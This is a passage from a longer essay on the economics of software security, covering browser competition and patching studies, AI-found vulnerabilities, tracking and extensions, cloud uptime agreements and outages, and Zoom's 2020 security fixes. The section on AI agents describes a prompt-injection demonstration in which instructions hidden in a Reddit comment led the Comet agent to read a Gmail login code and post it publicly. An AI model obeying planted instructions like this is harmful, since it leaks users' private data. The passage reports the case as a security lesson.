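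Google later sponsored two more comparisons for companies choosing a browser. Google's *Two new white papers examine enterprise web browser security* said that both research firms had documented their methods so that others could repeat the tests. Such sponsorship partly remedies information asymmetry, because a firm that expects to win has a reason to pay for evidence that buyers couldn't afford to collect. It works less well for weaknesses that all the competing firms share.

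### Whether people switched for security

Chrome accounted for 51.7% of desktop page views in January 2015, compared with 21.1% for Internet Explorer and 18.7% for Firefox, according to StatCounter. A rival service, which tried to count people instead of page views, still put Internet Explorer at 58%. Chrome was more secure than its rivals, but it was also faster. In one test of how quickly browsers ran the code in web pages, Internet Explorer 8 took five times as long as the first version of Chrome, and Microsoft and Mozilla needed more than two years to catch up.

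Tamary and Feitelson also asked 254 people to rate the importance of 25 browser features from 1 to 5. For some of these features, the table shows how many people gave a 4 or a 5.

| Feature | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Browsing continues when one site or plug-in crashes | 78% |
| Warnings about harmful sites | 75% |
| Reopening pages after a crash | 72% |
| Built-in viewer for PDF documents | 68% |
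| Asking sites not to track the user | 64% |
| Silent automatic updates | 48% |
| Sandboxing | 39% |

The researchers recruited people through Reddit and computer science students' Facebook groups, so participants probably understood sandboxing better than most people. Even so, far more of them valued a PDF viewer than sandboxing. They cared about security when they could see it working, as with a warning page, but gave less weight to less visible protections.

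Demand for reliability, which any user could notice, helped fund the groundwork for browser sandboxing, a security measure few people asked for. When a browser puts web pages in separate processes, one frozen page no longer takes down the others, and the same separation makes a sandbox possible. Chrome had both separate processes and a sandbox from its first version.

Security rankings also don't match the changes in market share well. Internet Explorer scored higher than Firefox throughout the study, yet Firefox was still gaining users from it in 2009, and Chrome later gained market share largely from Internet Explorer. Tamary and Feitelson concluded that technical superiority could explain Chrome's rise, but they couldn't rule out a large effect from Google's brand and advertising. Speed and convenience probably did more than security to make people switch. A reputation for poor security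 may still have made people more willing to leave Internet Explorer, much as it had made Linux more attractive to companies that wanted to save money.

### How many rivals are enough

One browser may be too few, but in Jo's mathematical model, security doesn't keep improving as more browsers enter the market.

In the model, n firms each offer a free browser, and everyone uses exactly one. A share B of users is loyal and never switches. The others divide themselves according to security, so a browser that is twice as secure as its only rival gets two-thirds of them. Each user brings in revenue a. Reaching a security level s costs φs²/2, where φ measures how expensive security is, so doubling the level quadruples the cost. If every firm chooses the level that earns it the most, given what the others choose, they all settle on

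s* = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Setting a/φ to 1 gives these levels of security:

| Number of browsers | No loyal users (B = 0) | Three-quarters loyal (B = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because people need a browser and have no alternative. Spending begins when a second firm enters, but each additional rival slightly reduces what every firm spends. To see why, suppose all the browsers are equally secure and one firm makes its own 10% more secure. With two browsers, its share of the users who can switch rises from 50% to 52.4%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. With four, it rises from 25% to 26.8%, a gain of only 1.8 points for the same expense.

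Loyalty has a larger effect than the number of rivals. When three-quarters of users never switch, security halves at every level of competition, because √(1 − 0.75) is 0.5. The loyal users of a dominant browser also reduce its rivals' spending by leaving fewer people to win over. Loyal users here include people who don't know the alternatives or don't want to move their bookmarks and passwords. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) notes that browser users tended to default to a single product.

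The jump from zero to 0.50 resembles Microsoft's return to browser development in 2005, though the company kept issuing patches even when it most neglected its browser. The model's most doubtful assumption is that users can judge a browser's security perfectly and care about nothing else. If most people choose a browser for its speed, even a market with several rivals may produce much less security than the table shows.

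Jo then tested the model on 586 cases of browser vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported between 2007 and 2016. Companies took an average of 100 days to release a patch. With one fewer competitor in the market, they released patches about five days sooner, after allowing for the severity of the flaw, the age of the software and the trend over time. This benefit shrank or reversed when the company had more than 40% or 50% of the market, but that finding was statistically significant in only one of her two methods. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), a later version with data from 2009 to 2018, reported the same pattern.

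Five days out of 100 is a small effect, and the study behind it has limits. About three-quarters of the cases involved Internet Explorer and only 32 involved Chrome, so the result largely reflects how quickly Microsoft worked at different times. Jo counted any browser with more than 0.5% of the market as a competitor, but it is hard to believe that Microsoft's engineers sped up by five days because a browser with 0.6% of users had disappeared. The number of competitors also never fell below four, so the data can't be used to test the model's most important prediction, the difference between one browser and two.

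Other factors affected patching time more than an additional rival did. Mozilla fixed flaws about 25 days faster than Microsoft. Companies also patched nearly 50 days sooner when details of the flaw became public on the standard schedule instead of later. Some of that difference may exist because fast patching led to on-schedule disclosure, since the programmes that collected these reports usually published the details once a patch was ready. But a deadline that a company can't control may well speed up patching more than one more rival does.

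### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that competition made companies patch faster. They looked at flaws that affected several companies' products and compared patching times by how many companies shared the flaw. Companies patched faster when direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets did.

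The two studies may both be right, because they measured different kinds of competition. Jo counted the browsers on the market, while Arora and colleagues counted the companies that had to fix the same flaw. When several companies share a flaw and one fixes it, the other companies' customers can see that a fix is possible and that they don't have it. The first patch can also show attackers where to look, which would explain why companies hurried even when the others sharing the flaw weren't their rivals. A browser maker faces no such comparison when only its own product has the flaw. Arora and colleagues also studied a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003, whereas Jo studied only free browsers over a later decade.

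Shared flaws have since become much more common in browsers. In early 2020 Microsoft moved its newer browser, Edge, to Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. A flaw in that code can affect Chrome, Edge and several smaller browsers at once. If Arora and colleagues are right, Microsoft has a strong reason to release its own fix quickly whenever Google publishes one. But attackers also gain more from each flaw they find, which the Atlantic Council identifies as a danger of concentrated browser markets. De Cornière and Taylor (2024) treat this as a drawback of size in *A model of information security and competition*. In their model, a larger firm is a more valuable target, so each new customer makes the product slightly more dangerous for the others unless the firm invests in security.

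iPhone browsers differ less than they appear to, because in most countries Apple requires them all to use its own engine, the part that interprets web pages. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns against such restrictions, points out that people on most other systems can switch browsers while they wait for a patch. An iPhone owner who switches may still be exposed to the same vulnerability.

### AI and the backlog of old flaws

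After two decades of competition, browsers still contained hundreds of serious vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. AI systems began to find them in large numbers in 2026. Over two weeks in February, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

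Mozilla then built its own system, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The system gives an AI model one part of Firefox's code, tells the model that the code contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers it. The model can run its tests and discard ideas that fail. Earlier models had mostly produced plausible reports that wasted engineers' time, and requiring a working test filtered out most of those.

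In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It had found 271 of them with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that an ordinary visit to a web page could trigger them. One was 20 years old. A high-severity bug alone may not let an attacker take over a computer, since most attacks must also escape the browser's sandbox. SecurityWeek suspected at first that many of the 271 were minor, because the official advisory credited Claude with only three. Mozilla later explained that it groups internally found bugs into a few entries.

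Some of Firefox's earlier defences held up well. Researchers had previously escaped its sandbox by tampering with the shared templates that the browser's trusted code uses to build objects. Mozilla had responded by locking the templates instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's logs showed that the AI tried many times to escape this way and failed.

Google similarly fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome in mid-2026, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Earlier in the year, its AI had found a flaw more than 13 years old that let a compromised page process trick the browser into reading files from the user's computer. By March 2026 outsiders had sent Google more bug reports than in all of 2025, so the company rewrote its bug bounty rules to favour flaws that its own tools were missing.

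Discoveries continued into the autumn. Firefox 159 included 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), and Chrome 158 fixed 204 security issues in November (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that month and proposed fixes (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*). Attackers can use the same skills. In laboratory tests, an unreleased Anthropic model built five working attacks on Chrome, Safari and other major software (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows*).

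Finding flaws had become cheaper, though users had not become more demanding. The lower cost makes protective work worthwhile even if customers notice no more harm than before. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Such researchers are rare and expensive, and competition had never given browser makers enough reason to hire as many as they would have needed to find these bugs. Repairs still need people, and more than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort, although Google now uses AI to draft fixes for most of the vulnerabilities it finds.

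### Tracking, extensions and AI agents

Browser makers have worked much harder to keep out intruders than to limit tracking by advertisers. In Tamary and Feitelson's survey, 64% of people thought it important that a browser could ask websites not to track them. This feature was easy to build and offered little protection, since websites could ignore the request. Even so, Chrome was the last of the three browsers to add it, in version 23. Google, which makes Chrome, got about 90% of its revenue from advertising related to search.

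The same difference appeared with third-party cookies, small files that let an advertising company recognise one browser on many websites. Someone who reads about a medical condition on one site may then see advertisements for treatments on another. Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies in 2020. Google promised in January 2020 to remove them from Chrome within two years, postponed this several times, and abandoned the plan in 2024. Britain's competition regulator complicated the plan because it feared that removing the cookies would hurt other advertising companies and strengthen Google. Google also had less reason than Apple or Mozilla to want a solution.

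People who disliked tracking could switch to Firefox or Safari for free, but most Chrome users didn't. The harm from tracking is usually small, delayed and hard to trace to a browser. Mozilla's independence is limited because most of its money comes from search companies that sell advertising.

Extensions, the small programs people add to a browser to block advertisements, store passwords or find discount codes, are another weak point. Many need permission to read every page the user opens. A sandbox does little against a malicious extension because the user has already given it access. Accuvant found in 2011 that all three browsers mostly lacked protection against bad extensions, so users who cared about this had no better product to switch to.

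Silent updates can make the problem worse. In December 2024 attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into giving them control of its Chrome extension. About 400,000 people used the extension, many because their employers wanted to prevent data theft. The attackers published a version that stole login information, and browsers installed it automatically.

Browsers with built-in AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user, including on accounts where the user is already signed in. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the AI system reads so that it will follow them. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated this on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When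 a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it looked up the user's email address, opened their Gmail to read a login code, and posted both as a reply to the comment.

Site Isolation couldn't have prevented this. It stops one website's code from reading another website's data, but the agent had permission to use both Gmail and Reddit, and it carried the data from one to the other. An AI agent can therefore bypass a separation that increased Chrome's memory use by more than a tenth.

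Corporate buyers noticed the danger early. In December 2025 Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being, much as it had advised them to look for alternatives to IIS in 2001. The same month, Google published its plans for a safer agent in Chrome. The plans included a second AI model to check each action, limits on which websites the agent could use for a task, and a request for the user's approval before the agent bought something or sent a message. Those requests may annoy people who want an agent so that they don't have to supervise their shopping.

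## Cloud uptime guarantees

Cloud providers, which rent computers and software to other companies, promise reliability in writing, something browser makers rarely do for security. The promise is a service level agreement (SLA), a contract term that sets a level of service, usually uptime, and states the remedy if the provider misses it. Downtime hurts paying customers, who notice within minutes and usually know whom to blame, so cloud computing meets the conditions for customer demand better than most software does. Providers spend heavily on preventing downtime, but the penalties in their contracts are too small to explain much of that spending.

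### What the contract promises

A typical guarantee covers EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one). The *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) commits AWS to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep EC2 available for at least 99.99% of each month if the customer spreads its machines across two or more availability zones, which are isolated sites within a region such as Northern Virginia. For a single machine, the figure is 99.5%.

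These guarantees define downtime narrowly. Under the 99.99% guarantee, EC2 is unavailable only when all of a customer's machines, in every zone the customer uses, have lost their outside connections at the same time. By this definition, a shop has had no downtime if its website takes 30 seconds to load or if it has lost every machine in one of its two zones. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* uses a similar definition and doesn't count interruptions of less than a minute. Both contracts exclude failures caused by the customer's own software or by events outside the provider's reasonable control.

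A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime and 99.99% allows 4.3. Measuring uptime over a longer period allows a longer single outage. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2020) points out that a promise of 99.9% over a quarter permits more than two hours of downtime, which could all come on the same afternoon.

Customers have to claim what they are owed. For EC2, they must open a support case by the end of the second billing cycle after the outage and supply the dates and times, the region, the IDs of the affected machines and logs that show the errors. Google gives them 60 days and also requires logs. The one charge AWS waives automatically is for a machine that was unreachable for more than six minutes of a given hour.

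The usual remedy for missed uptime is a service credit, which only reduces later bills, so a customer who leaves may get nothing. Both contracts call the credit the customer's "sole and exclusive" remedy, although AWS allows its main agreement with a customer to say otherwise, which helps buyers big enough to negotiate one. One reason for this limit is that providers can't tell what a machine is worth to the customer renting it. The same $3-a-month machine might run a chess club's website or the checkout of a large shop.

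Customers have been discovering the conditions on uptime guarantees for years. In 2011 an Amazon EC2 outage lasted four days for some users. The Register's *Amazon fine print limits potential credits for cloud outage* (2011) explained that Amazon's guarantee, then 99.95% uptime over a year, covered only customers who had spread their programs across several zones.

### What a 15-hour outage earns

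These are the current credits for customers who use more than one zone (at Google, on its standard promise of 99.99%):

| Uptime in the month | Downtime in 30 days | Amazon EC2 credit | Google Compute Engine credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% or more | Up to 4.3 minutes | None | None |
| 99% to 99.99% | 4.3 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 95% to 99% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 30% | 25% |
| Below 95% | More than 36 hours | 100% | 100% |

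Suppose an online shop pays $100,000 a month for its machines, and they are all unreachable for 15 hours. In a 30-day month, that is 97.9% uptime. Amazon would owe the shop a $30,000 credit, while Google would owe $25,000. If the outage cost the shop $2 million in lost sales and repairs, Amazon's credit would cover 1.5% of the loss. Even a full refund, which requires an outage of more than 36 hours, would cover only 5% of that amount.

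A $2 million loss from an outage is plausible. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a New Relic estimate that a high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour. New Relic sells tools for detecting outages, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

In practice the credit is often smaller, because it applies only to the service that failed. Uptime Institute's *The ultimate liquid cooling*, a collection of posts by data-centre analysts, gives the example of an application running on nine virtual machines and a load balancer, which distributes traffic among them. Each of the ten components costs $3 a month. If the load balancer fails for 43 minutes, nobody can reach the application, but the virtual machines are still running. Under Microsoft's terms the customer would get 10% of the load balancer's fee, or 30 cents on a monthly bill of $30.

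SLAs clearly don't compensate customers, and they don't punish providers much either, although one of those posts argues that they "punish, not compensate". The shop's credit costs Amazon 1.5 cents per dollar of harm, far below the 20 cents per dollar of noticed harm that failed to make the hypothetical vendor fix its flaw. The credits also rise in steps. Once an outage has lasted 7.2 hours, the provider owes nothing extra for the next 28.8 hours, so the contract gives it no reason to end the outage in ten hours instead of 30.

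The credit works more like a price for failure. If a backup system would cost more than the credits it would save, the provider can skip the backup and pay the credits, and the customer's contract offers no further remedy. But a provider that covered customers' whole losses would have to charge for it. If the shop had one such outage every five years, full cover would cost at least $400,000 a year, adding a third to its $1.2 million annual bill. Customers who lose little in an outage would not want to pay that. Those who lose a lot can look for cover elsewhere, and *Cloud outage insurance* (O'Brien and Page, 2024) examines separate insurance as a way to cover what SLAs leave out.

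SLAs give buyers a number to compare, and providers compete on it. AWS's *Amazon Neptune announces 99.99% availability Service Level Agreement* (2025) advertised a rise from 99.9% to 99.99% for one of its databases, which cuts the permitted downtime by 90%. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* (2016) promised 99.95% for virtual machines, and Google now promises 99.99% in most regions to customers who use several zones. These figures are promises rather than forecasts, and Uptime Institute warned that many providers' actual performance seemed to fall short of them.

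### Why providers pay for uptime anyway

The risk of losing the shop's business matters more than the credit. The shop pays $1.2 million a year, so an outage that makes it 2.5 percentage points more likely to leave costs the provider $30,000 in expected revenue in the first year, as much as the credit. Later years could add to that loss, because the shop might otherwise have stayed for a decade.

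Outages also attract far more attention than vulnerabilities. A survey by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring tools, found that companies' shares fell by an average of 3.4% after a single outage (Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). Telang and Wattal found an average fall of about 0.6% after the announcement of a software vulnerability. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction. A cloud provider can't easily hide a large outage, either. AWS has committed to publishing an account of every major outage and keeping it online for at least five years.

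Large buyers also press vendors for more uptime before they sign. Morgan Lewis lists negotiating leverage as one factor in how much uptime a vendor promises. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, describes how business customers affect uptime targets. Whole companies depend on Google's paid email and documents, so Google might promise 99.9% uptime per quarter, backed by contractual penalties, and set itself a stricter internal target. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target because YouTube served consumers and needed new features quickly.

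Cloud providers also depend on their own services. When Google's advertising system fails, Google can measure the revenue lost from each failed request. AWS builds many of its services on other AWS services, so a fault in one of its databases can stop its engineers' tools as well as its customers' online shops.

This spending mainly buys redundancy, meaning spare machines in several places. Suppose each of two sites is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about one minute a month. Amazon promises only 99.99% for two zones, which allows for failures that hit both at once. A bad software update can cause such a failure, as can a flood if the sites are too close together.

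### Error budgets

Redundancy helps little when engineers release the same bug to every copy of a system. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages at Google to changes to its systems. Stopping all changes would therefore improve uptime, but customers also want new features. Google manages this conflict with an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a period before its team must stop releasing changes.

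Thurgood's example is an online game that receives a million requests in four weeks. Its managers decide that 99.9% should succeed, which gives the team a budget of 1,000 failures. Monitoring software counts the failures, so the developers and the engineers responsible for reliability don't have to argue about them. If a new release breaks the scoreboard and 600 requests fail, the team can keep releasing features. But because one incident used more than 20% of the budget, it must investigate the cause and give at least one repair the highest priority. If a second bug then causes 500 failures, the total is 1,100, and the team must halt all releases except emergency repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

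Under the policy, a team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the error budget, but it may keep building features if a company-wide network problem did. Developers who can see their budget running out tend to ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to delay their launch. Google admits that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A frustrated team can also choose a looser target, and customers' expectations then limit how loose it can be.

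Google sets its own reliability target because the contract is a poor guide to daily decisions. *Service Levels and Error Budgets*, by the Google engineers Jones and Murphy, says that service-level agreements (SLAs) are the wrong tool for managing a service and that 100% is almost never the right target. Each further improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before, and users may not notice it. If someone's phone works 99% of the time, raising a service from 99.99% to 99.999% changes the success rate they experience from 98.990% to 98.999%. The difference is about one request in 11,000, and they would probably blame the phone for that failure.

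Google's test for buying more reliability compares the cost with the added revenue. For a service that earns $1 million, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% availability means that an extra 0.09% of requests succeed, which is worth $900. The improvement is not worth making if it costs more than that.

This is sensible for a free video site, but it counts only the provider's revenue. The shop in the earlier example lost $2 million in 15 hours, or about $133,000 an hour. Raising its uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% would prevent 39 minutes of downtime a month, worth about $86,000 at that rate. The provider's charges for those 39 minutes come to $90. Actual losses aren't strictly proportional to downtime, since a few short interruptions may cost a shop nothing, but the gap is still very large. A provider can narrow it by selling the extra reliability separately, which is roughly what it does when it charges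 more for machines in two zones.

The argument about phones also depends on failures being spread out over time. Users won't notice one failed request in 10,000 if each of them meets a failure only every few weeks. The same number of failures within a single hour would cut off everyone at once, including people calling a hospital.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, AWS's most popular region, Northern Virginia, began to fail. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm until 2:20 pm the next day. It started in the system that managed internet addresses for DynamoDB, the database whose design AWS engineers had checked mathematically.

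In that system, the Planner drew up lists of working addresses, and three Enactors in different zones copied the newest list into DNS, the internet's address book. There were three so that the work would continue if one failed, but that night two of them interfered with each other and brought DynamoDB down. One Enactor was running unusually slowly while trying to install an old list. A second installed a much newer list and started deleting outdated ones. Just then the slow Enactor wrote its old list over the new one, because it had checked only at the start that its list was the latest. The second Enactor then deleted that old list, which was now in use, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses. The automatic system could not repair the damage, so people had to do it by hand.

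DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 am, but other services had backlogs. EC2 uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When the database came back, so many servers tried to check in at once that their retries overwhelmed EC2. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am, its engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines, but EC2 did not fully recover until the afternoon.

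The analytics firm CyberCube soon estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, and uninsured losses added to that. The credits were probably small for most customers. DynamoDB was down for 172 minutes in a 31-day month, which gives uptime of 99.6% if every request failed. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* (2025) sets a credit of 10% of the DynamoDB bill for that level of uptime. EC2 machines that were already running stayed up, so customers who couldn't start new ones had no downtime as the EC2 agreement defines it. A company that spent $100,000 on EC2 and $5,000 on DynamoDB that month might have lost a day's trading and been able to claim $500 under the two agreements.

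AWS nevertheless did extensive repair work. It switched off the faulty address system worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add safeguards. It also began building a test for the recovery procedure that had failed in EC2, a better way to slow incoming work during overloads, and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer could remove at once. The credits were too small to explain this much work, but the outage had also been visible to customers and the public.

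The repairs mostly addressed the weaknesses that this outage had exposed. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the same region had suffered a similar outage four years earlier, which also began with DNS errors. According to InfoQ (2025), customers discussed spreading their work across regions or leaving the public cloud. Those who already kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use them throughout the outage, although the copies lagged behind. But some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't sign in to it in any region for about an hour and a half, because the software checked their identities in Northern Virginia. Paying for another region wouldn't have prevented this, and customers had little chance of discovering the problem in advance.

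### Later outages and what customers did

On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to websites and apps, for more than eight hours. Three weeks later, Cloudflare, which filters attacks and speeds up traffic for many websites, had an outage after a file doubled in size and crashed the software that read it. Visitors couldn't reach services including ChatGPT and X. On 5 December, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes because of a change it had made while protecting customers against a newly discovered vulnerability.

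The outages of 2026 had more varied causes. In February a clean-up program at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Haranas cites an analysis that found people might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the outage. In March drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The contract excludes events beyond AWS's reasonable control, so customers there probably had no claim to credits. In October a power failure at one of Google's three London zones disrupted services for banks and hospitals for about six hours.

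The largest outage came on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services failed around the world. Redmond (2026) reported in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that Microsoft said it lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though his own email returned after nearly 18 hours. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in the Windows servers that received traffic for its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled all three, but the defect made them stop responding under load.

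Microsoft's system then moved the traffic to other servers automatically. Kerravala (2026) reported in *Six days, six outages* that the problem spread worldwide after safeguards that should have kept it within one region failed. The bug dated from July, and Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Microsoft had encountered it before.

Many customers sought compensation. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软2026最严重宕机重创全球行业，部分客户寻求费用补偿* (2026) described them urging one another on Reddit to file claims. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 went down?* (2026) says Microsoft credits 25%, 50% or 100% of the affected service's monthly fee and rejects claims without the right evidence. A customer without email for the whole outage had 96.7% uptime that month. If the credit was half the fee, and email made up $4 of each employee's subscription, a firm of ten people would get $20. Office Watch's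 *Microsoft 365 outage credits* (2026) warned that a small business's credit was often only a few dollars, so many owners will reasonably decide the form isn't worth an hour of their time.

Filing a claim is much easier than giving up Microsoft's bundle, and it is too early to say how many customers will drop the bundle. Leaving the cloud wouldn't guarantee better uptime either. In the same week, a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware kept the bank's customers from logging in for much of a day.

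### What uptime leaves out

Cloud customers get reliability partly because they and their providers can both measure it, but an uptime figure covers only some of what customers want. DynamoDB's SLA counts a request as failed if it returns one of two standard error codes. If the database promptly returned a stock count of 40 boxes of a drug to a pharmacy that had none, the request would count as a success.

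Uptime Institute (2025) notes that cloud SLAs also offer no compensation for security breaches or poor performance. Uptime and security can conflict. Google's engineers describe a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, and consider it right to shut down the whole service during the repair. That shutdown would count against an uptime target, but leaving the contacts exposed would not. Microsoft put uptime ahead of security when it stopped replacing its signing keys.

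### Shared dependence

Uptime guarantees also don't cover whether customers all lose service at the same time. Suppose 1,000 organisations each rent from one of ten independent providers, and each provider is down for one day in 1,000. If they all move to a single provider with the same record, each organisation still loses one day in 1,000, so none has a reason to object, but they now all lose the same day. A hospital that could have ordered supplies by phone while its own systems were down finds that the supplier, the courier and the bank have stopped too. Although a customer can pay for its own backup, it won't pay another company to choose a different provider.

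The real market is closer to the single provider than to the ten. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Large providers probably have better engineers and more spare machines than small ones, so each customer may be right to choose them. Microsoft's November outage affected police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Haranas.

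Financial regulators have begun to treat cloud reliability as part of their job, because a cloud outage could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors oversee technology suppliers that the financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand information, inspect the companies and recommend changes. Britain has a similar scheme, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to finance.

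These powers address the risk that individual customers ignore, since a supervisor can ask what would happen if every bank in a region lost the same service. But they exist to protect the financial system. A hospital that rents machines in the same data centre benefits only if the provider makes the repair for all its customers, as Microsoft did when the Air Force pushed it to write safer code.

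## Zoom in 2020 and CrowdStrike in 2024

An angry cloud customer may need months to move to another provider, but in spring 2020 an angry customer of Zoom, the video-calling company, only had to send the next invitation from a rival service. Switching was much harder for CrowdStrike's customers in July 2024, when one of its updates crashed millions of their computers. They had installed its software, which watches for signs of attack, on nearly every machine they owned, usually under contracts of more than a year. Both firms changed how they worked after a very public failure, so comparing them helps show how much the ability to leave quickly matters.

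### Intruders and a false promise

Zoom designed its service mainly for companies with IT departments. Its daily users rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, according to Neowin's *Zoom to fix security and privacy issues in 90-day feature freeze*. Zoom counted a person who joined three meetings as three users. Many of the newcomers were teachers, families and support groups who had nobody to choose safe settings for them.

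Zoom was popular partly because people could join a meeting by clicking a link. Strangers could use the same links, and some intruded on school lessons and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings to shout racist abuse or show pornography. By the end of March 2020, the FBI was warning schools about "Zoombombing".

Zoom had also advertised end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a call on each participant's device using keys that only those devices hold. The company carrying the call can't listen to it, even if a government demands a recording, and neither can hackers who break into the company's servers. But the news site The Intercept revealed on 31 March that Zoom's servers held the keys. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then found that the encryption was weaker than Zoom had stated and that some keys had passed through servers in China.

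*Zoom CEO Eric Yuan takes a step in the right direction on privacy* lists several other complaints against Zoom at the time, including that it had secretly installed a server on people's devices, sent data to Facebook and tracked whether users were paying attention. The author pointed out that Zoom had no need to do this because it made its money from subscriptions rather than advertising.

Teachers noticed intruders in their Zoom classes at once, but almost no customer could have found out where Zoom kept its encryption keys. Customers reacted strongly to both problems once they knew about them. SpaceX banned Zoom in late March. In April New York City told its schools to stop using it, Taiwan's government barred it from official business, and Singapore suspended its use by teachers after intruders showed obscene pictures to pupils. Google, which sold a competing service, blocked Zoom's desktop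 program on employees' computers.

These departures were tiny compared with Zoom's growth. Its revenue from February to April was $328 million, up 169% on a year earlier. But most of the new users paid nothing and had joined only a few weeks earlier, so Zoom had little reason to think they would stay.

### Ninety days without new features

On 1 April 2020 Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, announced that the company would add no new features for 90 days and would assign its engineers to safety and privacy instead. The pause was longer than Microsoft's stand-down in 2002, and it came at a bad time because Google and Microsoft were rapidly improving their own video services and Google made its service free that spring.

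Zoom made the easiest repairs first. Arizona State University's *April 1, 2020* (2020), a notice to its staff and students, reported that Zoom had already removed the Facebook code from its iPhone app and dropped the attention tracker. Within days Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for schools and free users. A waiting room holds new arrivals until the host lets them in. Both features already existed, so changing the defaults took little work, though it made meetings slightly slower to join.

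Zoom also gave large customers a way to question it directly. As Zoom (2020) announced, it set up a council of security chiefs, hired Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos as an adviser, and began weekly public briefings led by Yuan. The council's members came from Netflix, VMware and Uber, among others, according to the University of Alberta's *Statement on Zoom's Privacy and Security Issues*. The members knew which questions to ask, which narrowed the gap between what Zoom knew about its product and what their employers knew, and probably helped smaller customers who used the same product.

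On 22 April Zoom (2020) announced version 5.0, with stronger encryption that also helped detect tampering, though Zoom's servers still held the keys. By the end of the 90 days, the company said it had added more than 100 safety and privacy features. It had not finished the promised report on governments' requests for user data, which it published later that year.

The best evidence that customers shaped this work comes from New York City's schools. The city's education department stopped using Zoom over a particular problem and negotiated with the company for about a month. In May, after Zoom fixed the problem, the department let schools return to a version whose settings it could control centrally.

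Tomei and colleagues use Zoom as an example of what outside audits can achieve, because it hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to assess its systems. The audits may well have guided the repairs, but Zoom commissioned them after journalists, researchers and intruders had exposed the problems, so customers' anger did more than the audits to start the work.

### Encryption for people who don't pay

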